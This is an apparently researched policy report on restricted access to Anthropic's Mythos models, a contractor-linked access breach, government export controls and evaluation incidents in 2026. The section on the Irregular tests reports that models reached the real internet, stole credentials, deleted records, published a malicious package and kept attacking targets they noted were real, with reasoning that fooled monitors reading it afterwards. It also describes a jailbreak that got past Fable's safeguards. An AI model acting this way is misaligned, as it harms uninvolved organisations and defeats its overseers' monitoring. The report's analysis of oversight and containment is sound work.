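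A separate Life Sciences Verification Program accepts applications from biomedical researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes both programmes as open to vetted organisations and keeps the 30-day storage rule as the default. Security customers who already had an exemption may keep it until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors data stored on the customer's own computers. Anthropic will have less data from this period to examine if it later suspects one of these customers of misuse.

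### The dispute over who chooses

By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two developers had gained a new kind of power over the security industry, because a company's success now depended partly on which models it could use. OpenAI was also vetting researchers and organisations for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards. In Axios' view, selective access lets a developer both limit dangerous uses and make money from the model.

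The list of launch partners lends some support to the charge of favouritism. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and their rivals could claim to have tested their own products with Mythos Preview only if Anthropic had admitted them too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude on their clouds. JPMorganChase was the only bank on the list. But these companies also protect enormous numbers of people, so a neutral judge might well have chosen most of them. The list doesn't prove favouritism, but Anthropic can't easily rebut the charge because it hasn't published its criteria or reasons.

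Governments had a different grievance, about their own access to the model. In April, Anthropic described continuing discussions with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, but named no other government. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, got access in June. During the first eight weeks, a European agency outside the programme would have had to warn hospitals and banks about a model it could not try.

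Britain was better placed, because its AI Security Institute had tested the model. But the institute's job is to measure what a model can do, and its access doesn't mean that other British bodies could use Mythos to search the software of the health service or the tax office for flaws. Bank supervisors face a similar problem, because they have to judge whether banks can withstand attacks that use such models. They can do this much better if they can run one or see the results from a bank that has.

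The argument for giving only a few organisations access at first is that when the maker of an operating system repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. A user who finds the same flaw can usually only report it and wait. A limited number of places therefore protects the most people if they go to the makers of widely used software. A small group is also easier to monitor, and misuse is a real possibility. Nolan reported that Anthropic had already caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into some 30 organisations.

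This argument is strong for shared software such as Linux and browsers, but weaker for programs that organisations write for themselves. No supplier will scan the booking system that a regional hospital built ten years ago, so if the hospital has no access, nobody searches the system for flaws until an attacker does. The shortage of people to write patches doesn't justify leaving the hospital out either, because its own staff could make the repairs. But the hospital may not have enough security staff to use the model safely, so tools that return only a patch may suit it better than direct access.

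The head start also only helps if defenders use it in time. According to CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, three bodies that promote computer security, concluded in a joint report that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. They warned that attackers would use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

### A neutral board or written rules

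Two earlier proposals address this dispute differently. The 2021 Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral staged release board choose the early users. Because the board would have no stake in the model, it could keep a harsh critic in the programme and admit people the developer would not think of or would prefer to avoid.

In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024), Edward Kembery and Tom Reed criticised developers' existing decisions about access as ad hoc, opaque and poorly supported by evidence. They proposed leaving these decisions to developers but having each one publish and follow a "Responsible Access Policy". At a minimum, the developer would test what a model can do under different kinds of access, assess the risks that different groups of users pose, and commit in advance to the conditions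 for granting or withdrawing each kind of access.

Glasswing fails the Stanford test almost completely. Anthropic selected the partners and consulted the US government, which is not neutral between American and foreign applicants. The terms also limited partners to cybersecurity work, so they could reveal little about how the model behaves in other work. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might be ideal for running such projects "in the medium term", but six months later it expanded its own verification programme instead.

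A board would have had drawbacks too. Its members would have had only weeks to learn about a dangerous unreleased model and judge dozens of applicants, because each week of delay shortened the head start. Anthropic could have avoided most of these problems by choosing the first 50 partners itself and letting a board choose the next 150. By June the urgent cases had access, and the lobbying had made it clear that a neutral judge was needed.

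Judged against the 2024 proposal, Anthropic's record improves over the year. In April it published the permitted uses and a general description of the partners, but no rules for admission. With Fable 5, it measured how a change in access affects risk. It reported that the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody in those tests tried to get around the classifiers. For tools that return only a patch or an alert, it argued plausibly, but without measurements, that the risk is lower. The October tiers and reasons for refusal come close to an assessment of different groups of users.

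Anthropic's commitments about granting and withdrawing access remain the weakest part. An applicant can meet the listed requirements for Red Team Access and still be rejected. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic. The rules are vaguest for Specialized Access, where the model has the fewest restrictions, because Anthropic sets no deadline and reviews each organisation together with the US government.

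Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized tier without requiring new approval for current models. It tells other applicants that running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify them for this tier, and that they must show which authorised tests they can't carry out with Red Team Access. Some early members might not meet these requirements today. Cutting off a partner in the middle of its repairs could leave known flaws unfixed, which is a practical reason for the exception, but a fixed date for reviewing the early members would have met that concern.

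Even without a board, Anthropic could make its choices easier to check by publishing, every three months, how many organisations had applied for each tier, their countries and sizes, and how many it had refused on each of its listed grounds. That would reveal any pattern of favouring large or American firms without exposing any member's security work.

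## Security failures at contractors: the Mythos access breach and the Irregular tests

When Anthropic restricted Mythos to chosen organisations, it relied on its contractors to keep outsiders from using the model and to keep the model contained during tests. Contractors failed at both in 2026. In April, a group of outsiders used Mythos Preview through the systems of a company that worked for Anthropic. During tests that the security firm Irregular ran for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, models from all four developers reached the internet and broke into real organisations' systems.

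### Outsiders on the first day

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group combined this person's access with a guess about where Anthropic kept the model. The guess drew on information that hackers had taken earlier from Mercor, an AI training startup.

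Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor. The claims about when the group got in, its regular use of the model and its motives all rest on an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg, and on screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model in April, but not of what it had done with the model before then.

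The same person said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That claim is convenient, but if true, it helps explain why nobody stopped them. Anthropic's monitoring looked for dangerous activity, and harmless questions from unauthorized users look the same as those from authorized ones. Anthropic's statement referred only to "a report", which suggests the company may have learned of the group from Bloomberg.

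The group had access for at least two weeks and still had it when Bloomberg published. Jungco (2026) wrote the next day, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, that Anthropic was still investigating and that it was unclear which vendor was involved. At that point, nobody had said publicly whether or when the group had lost access.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. With that many users, even a small risk per person makes a leak likely. If 2,000 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 86 per cent. But the person in this case worked for an Anthropic contractor, so a shorter list of partners might not have prevented the breach. Lindner also concluded,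 without offering evidence, that China must already have the model.

Attackers also target external evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to read internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But if an evaluator's key gives access to an unreleased model, anyone who steals the key gets early access.

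### How models left Irregular's tests

Irregular tests how well models can hack, usually before their developers release them. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which Irregular published in August, describes how the firm runs thousands of simulations for an assessment, typically within 48 to 72 hours. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers often remove a model's safeguards for these tests to measure what it can do without them.

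In one scenario, the model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company without noticing that it matched a real website's address. They told the models where to find the target in the simulated network, and in most runs the models stayed there. But the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, and in a few runs the models attacked the real site.

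Nobody seems to have acted on any of this until late July. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its tests and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That led Anthropic to search its records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July, found three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. At first it could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the break-in. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told it about a similar case on 29 July.

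| Developer | Model tested | Known effect outside the test | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An early Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, all in pre-release tests | Stolen credentials and data, deleted records, malicious code on 15 systems | 30 July for three incidents, the earliest from April; 9 September for a fourth, from January |
| OpenAI | Not named | Entry to one website, using a basic flaw and credentials for the site | 4 August, six days after Irregular told it |
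| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, according to press reports | Entry to one company and, reportedly, changes to its internal systems | 5 August |
| Google | A version of Gemini | Entry to three companies' systems; no harm, according to Google | 18 September, for a test in May |

Meta did not name its model, but Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified it as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a person who said the model had changed the other company's systems. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). Irregular's published assessment of the model is dated 9 July, so the test probably took place before the release or close to it.

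Google confirmed its case only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Gemini entered one company's service by guessing a password and two others by using login details it found in public online repositories, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said it had notified the authorities. Heather Adkins, who runs its security engineering, told Eastern Eye (*How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*) that Google had also made sure the three companies knew.

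Google saw no need to announce the break-ins because, in its view, its safety checks had worked: Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage. But ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes Irregular saying it told all affected developers in late July. If Google learned of the break-ins that way, the only check that worked in May was Gemini stopping on its own, and three companies went about two months without a warning.

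### What Claude did on the internet

Anthropic has published far more than the others about how its models behaved. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the real company whose name Irregular had used. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise and continued.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to access the company's database. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

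In July Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had been told they had no internet access and said they believed they were in a simulation. It took a harsher view on 9 September, after rerunning the models from several points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that Mythos 5 was on the real internet did little to change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

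The reruns also weaken the most encouraging result, that the research model stopped in the real incident. In most reruns, it continued the attack. Google's three cases need similar reruns, since a model that stops only half the time would still stop in all three cases one time in eight.

These findings matter for early access because Anthropic's Glasswing partners also had Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. In a simulated version of the faulty exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. But some partners use Mythos for authorised test attacks, and a partner that left internet access open during one would recreate much of what went wrong at Irregular.

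### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular attributes its mistake over the company name to human error and says the real website was little known. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also says they all stemmed from a single scenario and were "not materially separate incidents".

Anthropic's report contradicts the claim about a single scenario, because each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario and only one incident began with the shared name. Irregular also said it had waited to publish until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google did not confirm its case until September.

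The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes other objections. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins one incident. He also noted that Irregular gave three explanations for the name clash: a failure to check, the obscurity of the website, and the chance that someone registers a matching address after engineers design the test. Irregular's plan to check names again before each run would mainly address the last. The firm gave no total number of incidents and no dates, so outsiders could not verify its account.

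A simple rule blocking connections to outside addresses would have prevented these break-ins. Irregular's best defence is that these tests are hard to monitor, because a model in a hacking exercise is supposed to behave like an attacker and so constantly sets off ordinary security tools. This is a serious difficulty when a test needs the internet. It is a much weaker excuse when the network is meant to be closed, because any outside connection is then a fault and can be blocked without interpreting the model's behaviour.

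Checking a sample of transcripts afterwards was unlikely to catch the harmful runs. Anthropic's first search found six among 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only samples after the fact.

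### Who was supposed to watch

Anthropic says the tests had internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. It thinks either company could have prevented the incidents by checking the connections before the tests, watching the logs live or reviewing more transcripts. Irregular now wants to work with its customers to document each test's setup and assumptions. The contracts are not public, so it is unclear what they required, but each company seems to have relied on the other to keep the tests off the internet.

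Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had kept network logs of the tests and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He complained that the company's reply of 24 August had not answered these questions. He also asked whether Anthropic could now say that its three incidents were the only ones. A week after his letter, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

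Another open question is who may authorise a test with weakened safeguards. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta about this and about how it contains models and detects unusual activity. A developer has a strong claim to decide, because it knows the most about the model. But it can't judge the risk without knowing whether the contractor's network is closed, so the contractor should have to prove that it is before the test is approved.

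The organisations that the models attacked had not consented. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that a mainstream security company could face lawsuits and regulatory action for similar mistakes (*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). A contract between a developer and its tester can only divide the cost of such claims between them.

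### Closing the gaps

The Mythos breach is a reason for developers to control more tightly who at a contractor can use their models. A developer can give each person a named account that requires a second proof of identity, so that staff don't share a key. It can then spot an unexpected user and close one account without stopping everyone's work. It can also accept requests only from approved networks, though that might have done little against this group, which reportedly came through the contractor's own environment. Restricting each account to the models its owner needs would have been more useful, because knowing where to find Mythos would then not have been enough to use it.

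On 31 August, Anthropic published testing practices and asked every organisation that runs its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model. The tester must confirm this before every evaluation and keep the access keys outside the environment. Before a run, the tester should have the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment.

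Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The claim may be false, and in the Irregular tests it gave the models a reason to treat real websites as fake. The instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open. Clear instructions take almost no effort to write, but a reckless model may ignore them, so they can't replace a closed network.

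Under the new practices, testers must also monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds. Monitoring the traffic is particularly important because the model's reasoning can be misleading. When Anthropic tested some of its monitors on the old transcripts, those that read the reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because they were misled by the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

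The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access for an exercise that began on 25 July. Three days later its live security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It eventually found 19 unsanctioned events, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but no harm. The monitoring did not prevent the first breaches of the rules, but it detected unsanctioned activity within days, whereas such activity had gone unnoticed for months at Irregular.

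Anthropic's published practices require a monitor to alert a human but set no deadline for telling the developer or the victims. Even the institute took six days to inform OpenAI. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on notification as part of a review of its outside testing. A contract could require the tester to tell the developer within a day and the affected organisation once it is identified, even if the investigation has barely begun, since a company can change a stolen password without knowing why a model took it. Public disclosure can wait a little longer, but Google's case suggests that it also needs a deadline, because a developer may otherwise decide that the public doesn't need to know.

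### The halt and the embedded evaluators

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It resumed internal ones after a brief pause, and external ones had resumed under the new practices by 31 August, after what Reuters described as a pause of several weeks. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tested, until it had a new way to contain them.

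Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are free to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and the two sides can extend it. The agreement proved useful before METR reported anything, because Anthropic, while assembling material for METR, found the transcripts its first search had missed.

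In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work for an outside body but carry out their checks inside the developer. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI.

Embedded evaluators could see the early snapshots and internal records that outside testers often lack. But their presence at Anthropic would not by itself have exposed an open connection at Irregular. For that, they would need the right to inspect contractors' networks and logs. They would also need freedom to publish, and protection against a developer ending the arrangement because it dislikes their findings.

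### The cost to independent testing

Stricter rules make outside tests safer but can make them less informative. Real attackers use the internet to find tools, passwords and information about their targets, so a model tested on a closed network may look less dangerous than it is. The UK institute had allowed internet access in its test for this reason. Anthropic still allows tests of pre-release models with internet access if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. This exception is sensible, but it leaves the developer with a say in how realistic the tests of its own models are.

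Some precautions could hide behaviour that testers need to see. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution, because a model that can't succeed within the rules may look for a way around them. Yet faulty exercises revealed how far Mythos 5 would go to do so. Anthropic has since added an exercise with no permitted solution to its own pre-release tests. Outside evaluators should be able to run such exercises too, on fully isolated networks.

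The checks also take time. If an evaluator has 72 hours and spends 24 of them trying to break its own test environment, it has 48 left to test the model. A developer that requires these checks should therefore give evaluators the model earlier or accept a later release. A halt in outside testing makes the problem worse, because a developer that keeps its launch date during the halt releases a model that fewer people have examined.

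Large firms can afford a second sandbox and staff to respond to alerts at night, but a university group may not be able to. If developers admit only testers who meet every requirement, they may be left with a few commercial firms that depend on them for income. Developers could partly avoid this by paying for a secure test site that is open to any qualified evaluator and run by a body no developer controls. Evaluators could then keep their test questions private, so that no developer could train a model to pass them.

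## Executive Order 14409: the US government's part in choosing early users

When Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing in April 2026, it discussed the model with US officials but made the selection itself. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which federal officials help choose the early users of models that are especially good at hacking. An executive order is an instruction from the president to government agencies, and it can bind a company only if an existing law gives the president that power. Trump named no such law for this part of the order, so developers take part voluntarily. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export control law to restrict two Anthropic models, and critics began to doubt that a developer could safely refuse.

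### What came before the order

The government was already testing unreleased models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under agreements with the developers. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI made agreements with CAISI in May 2026. Testing helps officials judge who should get a model first, but it gives the government much less power than choosing those users does.

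Officials first planned to give the government 90 days with a new model, according to press reports summarised in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. They cut this to 30 days, which reportedly did much to reduce the industry's objections. The shorter period would also help defenders. If a rival matched Mythos in six months, the shortest time Anthropic expected, partners who had to wait 90 days to begin repairs would lose half of their head start, compared with a sixth if they waited 30 days.

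### Government, partners, then the public

The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In section 3, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The test must have a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

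Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether models they are still developing qualify. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Developers and the government also work together to select those partners.

The government therefore gets the model first, the partners get it next, and the public gets it last. Many press summaries leave out the partners. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, says the order asks companies to share models with the government before releasing them to the public. DW gives the sequence correctly. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's early access. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have a model before the public gets it, and Just Security points out that the developer and the government might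 never release it more widely. A bank outside the group therefore can't assume that it will get a covered model a month after the government does.

The order also leaves the choice of partners largely open. It gives a purpose (promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure) but no criteria, no application procedure, and no rule for what happens if the developer wants a partner that the government opposes. A rejected organisation can't sue under the order, because section 5 creates no enforceable rights. In section 2, Trump told officials to make security tools easier to obtain for small organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools may include covered models "where appropriate".

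The classified test measures a model's capabilities, and section 3 contains nothing about testing its safeguards. This is a serious gap because a test of the underlying model could not distinguish Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public, from Mythos 5, which it reserved for vetted partners. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so this part of the order would not apply to a model that was dangerous only in biology.

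Trump specified that nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This restriction applies only to section 3. In section 5, he preserved the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after releasing the two models, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints Bloomberg's report, quotes the main demand. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no end date for the licence requirement.

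The demand covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could in principle still use the models, but Anthropic shut both down for everyone because the letter took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

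### What prompted it

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic traced the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration believed Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

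Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, attackers could already get everything the method gave them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It added that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would be surprising, since CAISI is part of the department that had just restricted the model, but this description of its researchers' view comes from Anthropic.

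Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale would at least have given the two sides a common basis for their argument. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on the third, because a request to find and fix flaws takes little skill to write.

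The flaw in Fable also doesn't explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which partners already used without the cybersecurity safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) offers a possible explanation. US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If this influenced the directive, the government was also objecting to Anthropic's choice of early users.

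Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave a more general reason when he testified to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

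### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by sending it a private notice, called an "is informed" letter.

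Both provisions concern exports, and it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. A Fable customer sends a question to Anthropic's computers and receives an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

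Another reason the section on military intelligence fits poorly is that it concerns users from a short list of countries, whereas Lutnick's letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the government some basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but that worry hardly explains a ban that included civilians from allied countries such as Canada.

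Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a reply the government might make, that access may give away some of the technology because a rival laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned about this method, called distillation. The essay responds that an engineer can laboriously reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet the regulations don't count giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This comparison is convincing for ordinary customers. It is less convincing for a laboratory that sends millions of questions, but Lutnick did not distinguish between the two.

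Legion, a legal technology start-up with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the restrictions a week later, which probably left little for a court to undo, so the court may never rule on whether the department exceeded its powers.

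### When access returned, and for whom

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Selected partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| 30 June | Licence requirement lifted | Licence requirement lifted |
| 1 July | Users worldwide | Access restored, but Anthropic had not announced a date for every partner |

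On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the institutions on a list attached to his letter. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor reported that European officials and other US allies did not know when they would get either model back.

Four days later Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes the letter and notes that more than 100 security researchers had protested that the ban was hampering defensive work. While working with the government, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often in ordinary programming, so the settlement also inconvenienced customers.

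Lutnick attached conditions, and Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. DW reports that Lutnick could restore the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. Trump's order makes cooperation on future releases voluntary, but Anthropic had now promised it to get its products back on sale.

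The government kept a part in choosing early users of Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. From 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to foreign partners, but it wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the government to restore access for the rest of Glasswing's members, American and foreign.

### The framework nobody has published

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August. On 3 August a White House official told CBS News that it was final and that officials would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many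 Open Questions*, and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large AI companies have read the framework, while the White House left most open-source developers out of its preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has called for the framework to be published. Their exclusion from the preview doesn't show whether the framework applies to open models, whose weights anyone can download, and Conner lists the range of models covered among the unanswered questions. Open models would fit the order awkwardly in any case. The government and its partners could try such a model first, but nobody could choose the users once the developer published the weights.

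Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the safeguards on Fable 5 and the model behind Mythos 5.2. If developers had to wait for American approval before giving the institute a model, the institute would have less time to find faults before release, and Britain would learn later about threats its hospitals and banks might face.

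### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord, with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is also voluntary, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it sets no penalties for missed deadlines. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force.

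CNA (2026), which carries a Reuters report of that meeting, lists what the companies agreed to do. By 31 December, each would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and the companies would announce how they planned to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum standards for their internal controls and would "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

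These deadlines concern how a company controls its models and don't affect who gets a model first, but they could still make early access safer. Better controls might have prevented some of the break-ins during the Irregular tests if they had also applied to contractors. But the developers hire the auditors, so the value of the audits depends largely on whether auditors may publish their findings and whether a company can dismiss them for doing so.

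### Is it licensing by another name?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It contends that the June directive, the secret framework and the government's role in releases together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It also says the directive starkly contradicts the order's disclaimer.

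The order's text favors the government's side of this argument. Trump disclaimed licensing only under section 3, and Lutnick used a different power. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule in the order. The disclaimer protects developers much less than it seems to, but the government did not breach it.

The order's use so far supports the critics. For 18 days in June, Anthropic could not legally supply two of its models to foreigners without a licence. Anthropic had worked with the government before the launch to test Fable's safeguards. It could not have followed the framework, because the agencies had not yet written it. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

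Kessler's testimony is even stronger evidence against the claim that the framework is voluntary. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's process. A company may still decline to take part, but after that warning its lawyers will probably advise against it. The claim would be more credible if a developer released a covered model without taking part and the department took no action.

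Defenders of the government's role can reply that somebody has to check these models. A developer gains from an early release and can't know everything that intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers. Congress might take years to pass a licensing law, while Lutnick acted three days after Fable's launch. His department's spokesman, Benno Kass, defended its handling of the dispute by pointing to how quickly it had addressed its concerns. Both sides also agree that a check is needed. While protesting against the directive, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress conceded that the restrictions might have been legitimate.

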